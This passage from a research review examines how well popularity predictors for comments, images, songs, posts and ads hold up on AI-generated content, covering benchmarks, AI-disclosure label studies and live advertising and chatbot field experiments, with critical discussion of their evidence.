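*HotComment* by Wu and colleagues is a similar benchmark for online comments. It draws on about 43,000 articles and 34,000 videos from NetEase News, Tencent News and the video site Bilibili, and about 1.4 million comments on them. A comment counts as popular if it is among the 15 most liked for its article or video and has either more than 2,000 likes or more than 10% of the top comment's likes. A comment counts as unpopular if it appeared on the same day as the article or video and got at most ten likes.

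These definitions leave out most comments in between, so the predictor's task is easier than choosing between two decent drafts. They also overlap when traffic is low. If the top comment has 20 likes, one with five can meet both definitions. A comment may also have few likes because few people saw it, either because it came late in the day or because it was far down the page.

Tastes differ between platforms, so Wu and colleagues trained a separate predictor for each. Each predictor is a version of BERT, a small language model, and takes as input the comment and the title, keywords and description of the article or video. Wu and colleagues split the data by time and subject so that test items did not share topics with earlier training items, which is stricter than EngageNet's random split. The predictors classified 82.6% of comments correctly. Always answering "popular" would be right 60%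 of the time if every article or video supplied its maximum of 15 popular and ten unpopular comments.

A simulated audience gives a second score. A language model estimates what share of viewers are particularly interested in the subject, and statistics on internet users determine the mix of groups among them. The simulation ranked real comments with an average NDCG of 70.1. NDCG gives most weight to the top places and reaches 100 when the order is perfect. The result is difficult to interpret because a random order can also score well, averaging 77 when five of ten comments are popular.

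Wu and colleagues used the benchmark to test StyleCmt, their own method for writing popular comments. StyleCmt retrieves similar comments that were popular in the past and describes their style along four dimensions: language, imagination, emotion and cultural references. It combines these into a vector $\Psi_0$ that represents the community's taste. The generator then writes several candidates, and StyleCmt picks the one whose own style vector $\Psi_k$ points most nearly in the same direction:

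$$C_k = \frac{\Psi_k \cdot \Psi_0}{\|\Psi_k\|\,\|\Psi_0\|}$$

StyleCmt raised predicted popularity for every generator in the test. For four of them, Wu and colleagues also tried simply putting five examples in the prompt:

| Generator | Plain | With five examples | With StyleCmt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 76.7 | 77.4 | 82.2 |
| LLaMA3.1-8B | 47.3 | 67.5 | 73.5 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B (videos) | 72.5 | 78.9 | 82.1 |
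| LLaMA3.2-Vision (videos) | 62.0 | 70.0 | 75.1 |

StyleCmt selects comments for their resemblance to past hits, and the predictor that scores them was trained to recognise past hits on the same platforms. A comment can therefore score well by copying the form of a successful joke, even though real readers who have seen the joke many times may ignore it. The evaluation is not strictly circular, because StyleCmt does not train on the predictor's score.

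The other measures are no more independent. Wu and colleagues compare the wording of generated comments only with popular comments, and they have language models rate style on the same four dimensions that StyleCmt uses. It is also unclear whether StyleCmt is allowed to retrieve comments from the page it is writing for. If it is, it could copy from the answers used to measure similarity. The simulated audience does not depend on popular comments in this way, and StyleCmt also raises Qwen2.5-14B's score on it, from 70.2 to 84.5. However, the simulation runs on Qwen3-14B, and the two generators with the highest simulated scores are also Qwen models.

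For three of the four generators, putting five examples in the prompt produced more than half of StyleCmt's gain. Much of the improvement may therefore come from showing the generator what a comment on these sites looks like. The main results include no scores for real comments, popular or unpopular, so readers can't tell whether 82 is close to what a popular real comment would score. They also include no test in which real users saw the generated comments.

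### Reuse of generated pictures

Isajanyan, Shatveryan and colleagues (2024), in *Social Reward*, used reactions to generated pictures. They work at Picsart, a site where people edit pictures and share the results. They measure popularity by remixes, in which another user edits the picture. A remix takes more effort than a like, but it measures something different, because a plain colour gradient or an empty golden frame can be very useful to an editor without being especially attractive.

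The comparisons control for subject and follower count, because both pictures in a pair come from the same prompt and the same Picsart account posted all the pictures. In each pair, the popular picture was either in the top 1% by remixes over ten months or had been remixed by an influential user, and the unpopular one had no remixes.

To make sure that people had seen the unpopular pictures, Isajanyan and colleagues kept an unremixed picture only if it had more views than 99% of remixed pictures had received before their first remix. This rule does not equalise the two pictures' exposure, since a top picture can go on collecting views. HotComment has no such safeguard.

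The dataset has about 3 million pairs and remixes by 1.5 million users. Isajanyan and colleagues trained a version of CLIP, a model that represents pictures and texts as points in the same space. For a prompt at point $a$, a popular picture at $p$ and an unpopular one at $n$, training minimises

$$L = \max\left(0,\; \|a - p\|^2 - \|a - n\|^2 + \alpha\right)$$

which pulls the popular picture towards the prompt until it is closer than the unpopular one by a margin $\alpha$. On prompts that the model had not seen in training, it picked the popular picture 69.7% of the time. PickScore did so 62.6% of the time and an aesthetic score 55.3%.

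PickScore's result is surprisingly good, given that its correlation with likes on company tweets was only 0.07, which corresponds to ranking about 52% of pairs correctly. The Picsart pairs are easier because they contrast extremes. PickScore may also do better on them because all the pictures are generated, and visual quality can vary a lot among generated pictures for one prompt. It varies little among company tweets, since companies rarely post a picture with a deformed hand. A quality score could therefore help with the Picsart pairs even if it is of little use for the tweets.

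Isajanyan and colleagues then used Social Reward and PickScore to select pictures. For each of 100 prompts from PickScore's own test set, they generated 20 pictures and kept the one each model scored highest. Popular Picsart creators judged which of the two was more likely to succeed on the site. They chose Social Reward's pick 52% of the time and PickScore's 31%, with 17% ties. The test relied on these creators' guesses and did not count real remixes.

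The researchers also fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 2.1 on pictures that their model had scored. The new version won 75.6% of comparisons scored by the same model, which is again circular. Other scores, which were not used in the training, provide a partial check. The new version won 63% to 68% of comparisons on PickScore and 71% to 74% on the aesthetic score, so its pictures probably did look better. It won only 43% to 44% on the measure of how well pictures match their prompts. Some of the gain in appeal may therefore have come from following prompts less closely.

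### What each ranking supports

The Engagement Arena is reasonable evidence that Stable Diffusion 3 would produce more engaging company tweets than DALL·E 2 from the same prompts. It is poor evidence about generators with similar ratings, because nobody has measured how often its oracle, EngageNet, correctly picks the more engaging of two pictures for the same tweet. Khurana and colleagues could have estimated this for real photographs, since they had pairs of similar pictures that the same account had posted within 45 days of each other. They used those pairs to show the failures of other scores but did not report EngageNet's accuracy on them. The ranking also doesn't show whether generated pictures would do as well as a company's own photographs.

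HotComment's scores support the claim that StyleCmt makes comments more like those that became popular on these platforms, which is useful if a generator's comments otherwise sound out of place. The scores don't establish whether readers would like the comments more, and a judge that has learned from past popular comments is especially unsuited to evaluating a method that imitates them.

*Social Reward* has the most relevant test of the three for someone choosing between several generated pictures for one prompt, if the aim is to have people reuse the picture. Its accuracy is probably below 69.7% when the pictures are closely matched. The test provides less support for the fine-tuned generator, whose pictures may differ from those in the test and have no recorded remixes.

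## Whether predictors trained on human work transfer to generated work

EngageNet learned from pictures that companies chose to post, but the Engagement Arena uses it to score generated pictures. Researchers call such a difference between the items a predictor learned from and those it scores a distribution shift. EngageNet needed training on Flickr data before it could predict favourites even for real photographs on Flickr, and generated pictures may differ more from company tweets than Flickr photographs do.

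Generated work can mislead a predictor in two ways. Let $m_0(x)$ be the average reaction to item $x$ among people who take it for human work, and $m_1(x)$ the average reaction among people who think AI made it. If a share $q$ of the audience thinks so, the expected reaction is

$$E[\,Y \mid x\,] = m_0(x) - q\,[\,m_0(x) - m_1(x)\,]$$

A predictor trained on human work estimates only $m_0$. Its estimate may be poor for generated items, because the training data contain few items like them. Even a perfect estimate of $m_0$ leaves out the second term, which depends on how many people notice or suspect that AI was used and how much they mind.

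### Uniform style and unfamiliar combinations

AI-generated text is less diverse than human writing, as Wu, Ng and colleagues (2026) note in *AI Writing on Social Media Is Associated with Greater Engagement and Productivity*. This can make a predictor less useful even if everything it has learned still holds. Suppose its score has a correlation of $r$ with popularity among human drafts. Among generated drafts, the scores vary only $k$ times as much, while the part of popularity that the score can't explain varies as much as before. The correlation among generated drafts is then

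$$r' = \frac{k\,r}{\sqrt{1 - r^2 + k^2 r^2}}$$

With $r = 0.5$ and $k = 0.5$, the correlation falls to 0.28. If scores and popularity are normally distributed, the predictor picks the more popular of two generated drafts 59% of the time, compared with 67% for human drafts.

Generated items can also combine features that rarely occur together in human work. On a medical forum, a well-organised answer often comes from someone who knows the subject, but a generator can produce a well-organised answer with wrong facts. A predictor that has learned to reward good organisation would overrate that answer. Training a generator on the predictor's score can make its output even less like human work.

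### Answers written to order

In *Too Good to Be Real?*, Zhang, Xiang and colleagues (2026) tested transfer in both directions. They collected 1.17 million answers to 25,978 questions on Reddit, Quora and Zhihu, a Chinese question-and-answer site. Some questions attract far more votes than others, so they ranked answers within each question and divided each ranking into four engagement levels.

For their main experiments, they chose 900 questions and took one real answer from each level, from "bottom-ranked" to "highly viral". They then had four language models (Llama 3.1 70B, GPT-5.4, Claude 4.5 Haiku and DeepSeek-V3.2) write an answer to each question for each level.

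DeepSeek-V3.2 rated all the answers on ten qualities in three groups. Logic covers structure, evidence, depth of reasoning and counterarguments. Affect covers emotion and appeals to shared values, and expression covers readability and memorable phrasing. On a sample of 100 questions, the ratings for the three groups correlated with human ratings at 0.87 to 0.94. Predictors that used these ratings to work out an answer's level had the following results:

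| Training answers | Test answers | Rank correlation | Finds the top answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generated | Generated | 0.947 | 89.5% |
| Real | Generated | 0.759 | 80.0% |
| Real | Real | 0.359 | 43.5% |
| Generated | Real | −0.073 | 25.4% |

Random guessing would find the top answer 25% of the time.

The correlation of 0.76 is between the predictor's scores and the popularity level specified in each prompt. It shows that when a language model is prompted to write a more popular answer, a predictor trained on real votes for human answers usually scores the result higher. No audience voted on the generated answers, so the correlation is not good evidence that the predictor can judge them. The language model and the predictor could both be wrong about what readers would like.

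The generated answers were also easier to rank than the real ones. A model told to write a bottom-ranked answer can make it obviously poor, whereas a good real answer may end up at the bottom because its author posted it late.

Predictors transferred much better from real to generated answers than the reverse, probably because generated answers improved in every respect together. In DeepSeek's answers to subjective questions, the requested level correlated with logic at 0.64, affect at 0.55 and expression at 0.54. In real answers to the same questions, the correlations with engagement were −0.08, 0.06 and 0.22 respectively. A predictor that relies on expression can therefore rank both kinds of answer to some extent. Predictors trained on generated answers relied mostly on logic, which did not help them predict real votes. Logic accounted for 51% to 55% of the influence on their predictions,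 compared with 22% to 24% for predictors trained on real answers.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that language models give explicit logic too much weight. When a prompt asked for more engagement, the models added claims, evidence and step-by-step explanations for both objective and subjective questions. The correlations don't establish that explanations put readers off, because answers to the same question still differ in author and time of posting. For example, a carefully argued answer may take longer to write and appear after a quick joke has collected most of the votes.

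Chatbots judged the real answers poorly. Claude's ranking correlated with the actual ranking at 0.18, Llama's at −0.004, DeepSeek's at −0.08 and ChatGPT's at −0.13. A predictor based on a standard numerical representation of the text reached 0.21. The chatbots found the top answer only 8% to 16% of the time, which is worse than guessing. Tied scores may partly explain this. Some of the median correlations that Zhang and colleagues report are impossible without ties, and a tie for first place may have counted as a miss. The chatbots also were not trained on votes, unlike the predictors.

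### Preferred, but less human

Zhang and colleagues also showed 100 university students pairs of generated and real answers to the same questions, and asked which answer looked more human and which they would rather like or endorse. A majority judged the ordinary generated answer more human in only 6.7% of the 134 pairs, but preferred it in 60.4%. Together with the reported rate of disagreement between the two choices, these figures imply that the majority preferred the generated answer in 74 pairs even though it seemed less human.

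These were the answers with too much explicit logic, and the students still tended to prefer them. The researchers then tested OMRA, a method that removes over-explained passages and has a language model rewrite them. On average across the four generators, it closed 54% of the gap between the ratings of generated and real answers. Length was only part of the problem, since asking DeepSeek for shorter answers closed 34% of its gap, while OMRA closed 75% with answers of about the same length.

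The students preferred the OMRA answers in 67.4% of pairs. The 95% confidence interval (59.0% to 74.8%) overlaps with the one for the unrevised answers (52.0% to 68.3%), so the improvement may be due to chance. Making the answers more like real ones on the measured qualities therefore had at most a modest effect on how much the students liked them.

The test also differed from ordinary use of these sites because the students were paid to compare two answers side by side, while someone scrolling through a page may never finish a long explanation. Both questions appeared on the same screen, so one judgment could have influenced the other. Zhang and colleagues do not break the results down by engagement level, so the generated answers may have won mainly against real answers that few people had liked.

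### Songs from unfamiliar generators

A developer can avoid the jump from human to generated work by training on reactions to generated work. Husain and Herremans (2026), in *APEX*, did this with about 211,000 songs from Suno and Udio, two services that generate music. They converted each song's number of streams into a percentile $p$ and then into a score:

$$s = 100\left(\frac{p}{100}\right)^{3.106}$$

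A song at the 80th percentile scores 50, and a song in the middle scores 12. The score for likes works the same way. The predictor, APEX, uses only the audio. On held-out songs from the same services, its predictions correlated with the real scores at about 0.35 for streams and 0.41 for likes. If the scores were normally distributed, APEX would order about 61% of random pairs correctly by streams and 63% by likes.

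The transfer test used votes from Music Arena, where people compare two songs generated from the same prompt. Husain and Herremans collected 1,259 votes on songs from eleven systems that were not in APEX's training data. They measured success by AUC, for which 0.5 is chance:

| Method | AUC |
|---|---|
| Choose the song with more predicted likes | 0.518 |
| Choose the song with more predicted streams | 0.557 |
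| Choose the song with higher predicted aesthetic quality | 0.527 |
| Best classifier fitted to the votes, without aesthetic scores | 0.614 |
| Best classifier fitted to the votes, with aesthetic scores | 0.642 |

With this many votes, chance alone typically moves the AUC by about 0.016, so predicted likes were not clearly better than guessing, and predicted streams were only slightly better. APEX had predicted likes more accurately than streams on the held-out songs, so its accuracy there did not show which score would transfer better.

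The last two figures come from classifiers that Husain and Herremans fitted to some of the votes and tested on the rest, so the classifiers could learn how to weigh APEX's scores for these eleven systems. If each system's songs have a typical pattern of scores, the classifiers may also have learned which systems people prefer. A developer with no votes on a new system could not expect an AUC of 0.64. The best classifier was much better on instrumental music (0.686) than on songs with vocals (0.560). Husain and Herremans attribute the gap to flaws in AI-generated singing that are hard to detect from the audio representation.

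The weak results may have causes besides the new systems. A vote between two songs is a different outcome from a stream or a like, and two songs from one prompt are more alike than two random songs. Streams and likes for songs from the new systems would help separate these explanations, but Husain and Herremans tested APEX on those songs only against votes.

### AI writing on LinkedIn

Audiences may also react to AI authorship itself. Wu and colleagues studied 995,629 LinkedIn posts of at least 50 words from June 2025 to February 2026. A detector called EditLens scored each post from 0 to 1 for how heavily AI had written or edited it. Among posts by the same author, a score 0.1 higher was associated with 1.5% more reactions and comments.

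The posts with more AI writing were longer and had fewer links, and both features were associated with more engagement. A post twice as long as the author's other posts received 24% more engagement, and a post with a link received 17% less. Once the researchers held these and eight other features constant, the association between AI use and total engagement almost disappeared, though a small association with comments remained.

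On LinkedIn, where people mostly did not disclose their use of AI, it made little difference to a post's popularity beyond features such as length and links. This is mildly encouraging for predictors trained on human posts, because they can take account of those features. But the result is an association, and it could hide a real penalty for using AI. People may use AI mainly for posts they care about, which might have done better anyway. Detector errors would also weaken any association, and the detector placed 6.6% of posts from before the release of ChatGPT in its most AI-like class.

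Comparing posts across authors, Wu and colleagues found that the highest AI score was associated with about 23% less engagement than the lowest, after adjusting for length, links, topic, timing and available follower counts. The difference vanished when they compared each author's posts only with that author's other posts. A predictor trained on posts from many accounts could therefore learn to predict less engagement for an AI-like style because of the people who tend to use it.

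Authors who increased their AI use over time gained 5.6% in engagement per post, and those who reduced it lost 6.4%. This doesn't show that AI use caused the changes, because someone who decides to take LinkedIn more seriously may start using AI and also choose better subjects or reply to more people.

### Discussions with AI tools

Random assignment rules out this kind of explanation. For *The Impact of Generative AI on Social Media* (2025), Møller, Romero and colleagues put 680 Americans into groups of five for short online discussions about pets, oats and universal basic income. Some groups had no AI, while the others had one of four tools based on GPT-4o: a chat assistant, conversation starters, feedback on drafts or ready-made replies. Nobody told the participants whether the comments they read came from AI.

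All four tools made comments longer and led to more dislikes. Participants in the groups with the chat assistant or the conversation starters also found comments less informative and lower in quality. The ready-made replies did better, as they also drew more "love" reactions. On LinkedIn, length accounted for about 60% of the association between AI use and engagement, but in these discussions longer comments were not better received.

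The experiment measured the effect of giving a group an AI tool, which is broader than the effect of AI-written text. Only 13% to 19% of comments in the groups with the chat assistant or the conversation starters overlapped directly with the AI's wording. Participants also knew such tools were available to them, and those in the AI groups suspected 38% to 44% of the others of using AI, compared with 14% in the groups without it. The dislikes could reflect weaker comments, suspicion of AI or both.

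### What a label changes

Researchers can separate the quality of generated work from the reaction to its origin by varying the two independently. *Perceptions of AI-generated profile pictures* (2026) describes such an experiment with 817 US adults. They rated AI-generated portraits higher in quality than professional photographs of the same people, but their ratings fell when a notice disclosed the use of AI. A predictor given only the pictures might correctly score the generated ones higher and still overestimate how people would rate them when labelled as AI-generated.

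Seeger, Wessel and Lehrer (2026), in *AI Content Labeling and User Engagement on Social Media*, changed only the label on otherwise identical content. They showed Instagram profiles to 325 people in one experiment and 371 in another. According to a summary from their university, Sørensen's *AI labels reduce social media engagement*, the label "AI-generated" lowered emotional engagement with emotional posts by about 46 percentage points, and "AI-enhanced" lowered it by about 24. For informative posts, the falls were about 27 and 13 points.

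These participants knew they were in a study, but disclosure also reduced engagement in a field experiment. *The Impact of Realism and AI Disclosure on Virtual Influencer Effectiveness* covers more than 1.8 million consumers. Disclosing that an influencer was AI-generated reduced link clicks and three-second video plays, especially if the influencer looked very human. The effect reversed among people who had already interacted with virtual influencers, so it may change as audiences become used to AI.

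Carney, Riveros and Tully (2024), in *Made with AI*, compared TikTok posts from before and after the platform made disclosure mandatory. According to Sherlock Communications' *How Are Audiences Reacting To AI Content Labels?*, disclosed posts in this comparison received 7% to 8% fewer likes. TikTok did not assign the labels at random, so other differences between the posts may have contributed, but eight preregistered experiments by Carney and colleagues also supported the finding. They traced the drop to a weaker sense of connection with the creator and ruled out concerns about content quality as the cause.

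Other experiments found little or no effect of labels. Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling AI-generated media online*, showed misleading AI-generated images to 7,579 Americans. A label saying only that AI had made the image reduced belief in the post's claims but had little effect on whether people said they would share or like the post. *Examining the Impact of Label Detail and Content Stakes on User Perceptions* (2025), a study with 105 participants, found that more detailed labels did not change engagement. The research firm MediaScience tested four kinds of label on video ads and saw no decline in any measure of performance, according to TV Technology's *Study: AI Labeling Does Not Hurt Video Ad Performance*.

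The type of content may explain much of the disagreement. A travel influencer's sunset photo loses some of its appeal if nobody was there to see the sunset, while an ad or a shocking news image depends less on a bond with its creator. A label also only has an effect if people notice it. Sørensen quotes Wessel as saying that many platforms make labels easy to overlook, and cites Meta figures in which only about 0.006% of users engaged with them. Experiments that draw attention to a label may therefore overstate its effect in an ordinary feed.

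If a label lowers engagement by the same proportion for every draft, a predictor trained on unlabelled human posts will promise too much but still rank the drafts correctly. It will make mistakes when it compares generated drafts with human ones. A penalty that depends on the content can also change the order of the drafts. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a predictor expects an emotional draft to get 8% more engagement than an informative one, and that a label costs the emotional draft 15% and the informative one 5%. The emotional draft then gets

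$$\frac{1.08 \times 0.85}{0.95} \approx 0.97$$

times as much engagement as the informative one, so the predictor chooses the wrong draft. Posts from before labels became common can't teach it otherwise. In the European Union, rules that took effect on 2 August 2026 now require clear identification of certain kinds of AI content.

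## Field experiments in which optimised content met real audiences

A live test measures how an audience reacts to the generated content itself, which a transfer test can only estimate. Most published live tests come from advertising, where advertisers routinely compare versions of an ad and a platform can randomly assign different generators to thousands of advertisers.

### AdLlama on Facebook

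Meta's test of its ad writer AdLlama is among the largest of these experiments. Jiang and colleagues trained AdLlama's predictor on pairs of texts from the same ad, with each text shown on Facebook at least 2,000 times. People click on property ads and restaurant ads at very different rates, so a model trained on raw click-through rates has to learn many differences that don't help it choose between two wordings. Comparing texts from the same ad avoids this problem.

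The generator was a version of Meta's Llama 2 that had already learned to imitate curated ads. Further training maximised

$$E[\,r(x,y) - \beta\, D_{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) - \alpha\, \mathrm{length}(y)\,]$$

where $r(x,y)$ is the predicted score of text $y$ for ad $x$. The second term is the usual KL penalty, and the third penalises long texts. Even with both penalties, the score kept rising after the texts had started to become repetitive or irrelevant. Jiang and colleagues therefore used a second predictor, trained on different data, and a small round of human ratings to decide which saved version of the generator to use.

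For ten weeks in early 2024, 34,849 US advertisers randomly received either AdLlama or the older imitation model. Advertisers with AdLlama had a 6.7% higher click-through rate (CTR), at about 3.3% compared with 3.1% (p = 0.03). The size of the gain is quite uncertain, because the standard error implies a 95% interval from 0.7% to 13%. The raw totals differed more, with a CTR of 3.44% for AdLlama and 3.04% for the imitation model, but the 6.7% estimate is probably more reliable because it adjusts for each advertiser's earlier CTR.

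Both groups had an AI tool, so the test doesn't show whether AdLlama writes better ads than people do. Some of the gain may also have come from the number of variations rather than the quality of the texts. Advertisers with AdLlama created 18.5% more variations, about 19.9 each instead of 16.8, which gave Facebook's delivery system more to choose from, and that system favours the variations that perform best. However, the CTR covers all the ads an advertiser created to prompt an immediate action, including any with purely human text, so the effect of each AI-written text could be larger than 6.7%.

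Advertisers also decided which texts to run and could edit them first. They may have rejected the strangest ones, so a system that published everything AdLlama wrote might have done worse. The experiment measured clicks, so it doesn't show that the ads sold more. AdLlama had only one round of training on past ads, and Jiang and colleagues suggest using the results of generated ads in later rounds.

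The paper did not report how well the predictor ranked generated ads, or how large a gain it had predicted. A real gain of 6.7% would be reassuring if the predicted gain had been 7%, but not if it had been 30%.

### A more accurate predictor at JD.com

If predicted scores guide a generator towards what people click on, a more accurate predictor should produce a larger real gain. Chen, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *CTR-Driven Advertising Image Generation with Multimodal Large Language Models*, came close to testing this for the Chinese retailer JD.com. Their generator describes a background for a product, and an image model then draws it around the product photograph. For each of 32,000 products, a predictor compared pairs of finished pictures, and the generator learned to prefer the description that had produced the higher-scoring picture.

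The predictor picked the picture with the higher CTR in 58.6% of pairs, while general chatbots such as GPT-4o were close to 50%. In a one-week test with over 10 million impressions, the trained generator's pictures had a 7.4% higher CTR than the untrained version's. Training with each of two older, less accurate predictors instead gave gains of 3.9% and 3.7%. This is some of the best evidence that a predictor's accuracy on held-out pairs matters for results with real audiences, but it rests on only three predictors and the researchers give no margins of error.

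The training also made backgrounds suit their products less often, which the predictor did not prevent. Advertising professionals judged 1,000 pictures, and the share with a suitable background fell from 84.2% to 59.7% over five rounds of ordinary preference training. One reason might be that a sporty background attracts clicks for running shoes and the generator then uses it for cosmetics. When the researchers added a training term that rewards a description more with its own product than with a mismatched one, the share fell only to 79.8%.

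Ordinary training still raised the click-through rate by 5.7% in the live test, but professionals had made sure that the pictures matched their products, so the result can't show how shoppers would have reacted to the mismatched ones.

### Product titles at Alibaba

A generator can also learn from live results without a separate predictor. *CTR-Driven Ad Text Generation via Online Feedback Preference Optimization* (Chen, Ren and colleagues, 2025) tested this with product titles on a large shopping platform. In the first attempt, the team trained a generator on 50,000 pairs in which an AI title had got more clicks than the human one, but its new titles beat human titles only 42.1% of the time.

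They blamed noisy data. To test this, they trained the generator on products with different amounts of traffic and measured how often it gave the higher probability to whichever title in a pair had received more clicks. It did so for 52.3% of pairs after training on products with at most 100 page views, 54.9% with 100 to 500 views, and 57.6% with more than 500. If two titles have true click-through rates of 3.0% and 3.3%, the better one gets more clicks in only about 56% of tests, excluding ties, when each title has 100 views. With 10,000 views each, it gets more clicks in about 89%.

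For the second attempt, called CTOP, they had a model write five titles for each of 200,000 products, each in the style of a different successful title. A two-week test produced 500,000 pairs of a winning AI title and its human rival. Each pair adds

$$L = -v \log \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta(d_w - d_l)}}, \qquad d_y = \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)}$$

to the training loss. Here $d_y$ measures how much more likely the generator has become to write title $y$, for the winner $w$ and the loser $l$. This is the Bradley–Terry loss again, with $\beta d_y$ in place of a predictor's score, so the generator acts as its own predictor.

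The weight $v$ depends on gain and reliability. The gain is the title's lead in CTR divided by the largest lead for that product, times 2.5. The reliability is 1 if the title also won in a second group of users under identical conditions, and 0.5 if it did not. If the second group confirmed a title with half the largest lead but not the title with the largest lead, the two therefore get equal weight.

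They then tested each method on a million new products:

| Method | Wins against human titles | Change in CTR |
|---|---|---|
| Simple prompt | 41.0% | −9.83% |
| Imitating one successful title | 48.7% | −0.6% |
| Training on the best AI titles | 52.3% | +0.92% |
| Training on unweighted pairs | 56.0% | +3.48% |
| Pairs weighted by reliability | 58.5% | +3.79% |
| Pairs weighted by reliability and gain (CTOP) | 60.2% | +4.76% |

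Unweighted pairs already gave 56.0%, so the weights account for less than half of the improvement over the first attempt. The better candidates and ten times as many pairs probably account for the rest.

When Alibaba deployed CTOP to all traffic, CTR rose by 1.11% and revenue per thousand impressions by 1.02%. The researchers don't explain why the gain was so much smaller than in the test. Some impressions may not have used a new title, or the new titles may have lost some of their appeal over time.

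Gains can also shrink because other parts of a platform already respond to real clicks. *Creative4U* (2025) describes a model that selects ad images on Taobao, Alibaba's shopping site. In month-long tests, it raised click-through rate by 2.4% over a bandit, a method that shifts traffic towards better-performing options. The gain was 1.32% when an online ranking system made the final choice in both cases, which probably left less for the selector to improve.

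### Predicted purchases at Baidu

Clicks are only a step towards what advertisers want. RELATE, an ad writer for the Chinese search company Baidu, aims at the conversion rate per impression, the share of impressions that lead to a click and then to an action such as a purchase. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *RELATE*, trained it on a predicted conversion rate along with rewards for quality and diversity. To see what each reward did, they added them one at a time:

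| Rewards | Predicted conversion rate | Diversity | Semantic quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length and format | 0.128% | 0.478 | 0.881 |
| + predicted conversion | 0.450% | 0.211 | 0.658 |
| + diversity | 0.320% | 0.894 | 0.621 |
| + relevance, correctness and legal risk | 0.184% | 0.923 | 0.935 |
| Full system | 0.203% | 0.965 | 0.939 |

Adding the conversion reward multiplied the predicted rate by 3.5 but more than halved the diversity score, because the generator began to reuse a few high-scoring phrases. The texts also became less relevant and less accurate. The full system uses the same rewards as the version above it in the table, but applies the penalties for common phrases and risky words to the words that caused them. Its predicted rate is less than half the highest in the table.

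In a live test, the full RELATE system raised the real conversion rate by 9.19% over an older production model. A generator trained only to imitate good ads raised it by 5.25% over the same model, so RELATE's conversion rate was about 3.7% higher than the imitation-trained generator's. Wang and colleagues call the improvement statistically significant but give no sample size or margin of error.

The full system's predicted rate was 59% higher than that of the version trained on length and format alone. The real gain was much smaller, at 9.19%, but it was measured against a different baseline, so comparing the two figures doesn't show how much the predictor overstated the gain. Wang and colleagues report no live test of the version with a predicted rate of 0.450%. If real conversions had risen 3.5-fold, as predicted, the loss of diversity might have been worth accepting, at least until users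 grew tired of the repeated phrases.

### Conversation length and retention in chatbots

An early series of live tests took place in 2023 on Chai, an app where people talk to chatbots that play friends, mentors or fictional characters. The chatbot wrote four possible replies to each message, and a small predictor chose one. Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, compared three things that it could predict. They gave each version to a separate group of new users for 30 days and compared the results with those of a chatbot without a predictor:

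| The predictor favours replies after which | Average conversation length | Users active on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| the conversation continues | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| the user does not ask for a different reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| both happen | +16.8% | +30.3% |

The version that lengthened conversations most was the worst of the three at keeping users. A company that had measured only conversation length would have chosen it. The retention figures have margins of error of about 4.5 points, so the difference between the last two versions may be due to chance, but the first clearly kept a smaller share of users than the third.

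All three versions still improved both outcomes, and choosing from 16 replies instead of four lengthened conversations by another 13.6%. Irvine and colleagues kept to four because extra replies cost more and could slow the chatbot down, and a one-second delay shortened conversations by 3%. Their paper is evidently an unfinished draft, with some results still marked "X", so its smaller findings need caution. Retention is also a form of engagement, and the tests didn't measure whether users were glad they had spent more time with the chatbot.

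### Predicted ranks and real ranks

*Offline-to-Online Creative Optimization with Generative Models and Adaptive Testing* (Lee, Samson and colleagues, 2026) reports a later Meta experiment that provides the clearest comparison of predictions with outcomes. The researchers trained a predictor on an advertiser's past A/B tests. A language model wrote five variants of a human text, received the predictor's ranking and wrote five more. The highest-scoring of the ten went to human reviewers. The researchers sent 40 AI and ten human versions of a promotional email to 5.1 million people and measured how many opened each.

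The version with the highest predicted score came 43rd out of 50, below the average human one. The real winner had been ranked 19th. Six AI versions beat the best human version, and the best of them had a 45.1% higher open rate. The next table compares where those six stood in the predicted ranking with what a random ranking would give on average:

| Part of the predicted ranking | How many of the six it contained | Average for a random ranking |
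|---|---|---|
| Top 10 | 0 | 1.2 |
| Top 20 | 4 | 2.4 |
| Top 30 | 5 | 3.6 |

Lee and colleagues conclude that the predictor can't pick a winner but is useful for assembling a set of versions to test. The ranking only weakly supports this, since a random ranking would place at least five of the six in the top 30 about 22% of the time. The AI versions were hard to rank because each had already won a contest on the same score, which leaves smaller differences to detect.

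The predictor may have helped more while the emails were being written. In a separate offline study, Lee and colleagues used one predictor to guide the rewriting and another, trained on different experiments, to score the results. One round of guided rewriting raised the average score enough for an expected win rate of about 57% against the first drafts, but further rounds lowered the score. This improvement is again only predicted, and the live test can't show what the predictor contributed because it included no AI emails written without it.

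AI versions also did well partly because there were more of them. They made up 40 of the 50 emails, so one would win 80% of the time even if AI and human emails were equally good on average. Eight of the top ten were by AI, which is exactly their share. In two further campaigns, the best AI version beat the best human one by 46.7% (a push notification with ten AI and three human versions) and 36.2% (an email with 25 AI and seven human versions). Leads of this size make testing many AI versions worthwhile for an advertiser with millions of recipients, whether the benefit comes from the predictor or from having more versions. Lee and colleagues did not report purchases.

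Some researchers hope to replace A/B tests with predictions. In Spotify's *When Can LLMs Replace Humans in A/B Tests?*, language models' predictions recovered the real effect in Upworthy's headline tests after calibration on human data, but only with certain calibration methods. Researchers can't check those methods' assumptions for a new version without testing it, and the assumptions become less plausible the more the new version differs from past ones.

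### Tests with little or no gain

The neighbourhood network Nextdoor found that better-sounding text can reduce engagement. Its notification emails used the first few words of a user's post as the subject line, such as "There is a petition in Papillion to try and get". ChatGPT's version, "Support backyard chickens in Papillion, NE!", received 56% as many clicks per showing. *Let AI Entertain You* (Zeng, Yang and colleagues, 2023) reports that ChatGPT's subject lines reduced user sessions across the site by 6.5%. Telling ChatGPT to extract a phrase from the post instead of writing a new one limited the loss to 2.8%.

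They then trained a predictor on about 50,000 pairs of original and ChatGPT lines whose CTRs differed by more than 10%. It picked the line with the higher CTR 66.85% of the time. When it chose between the original and ChatGPT's extracted phrase for each post, sessions were 1% higher than when the original was always used. Adding the predictor turned a loss into a small gain, partly because it kept many of the original lines.

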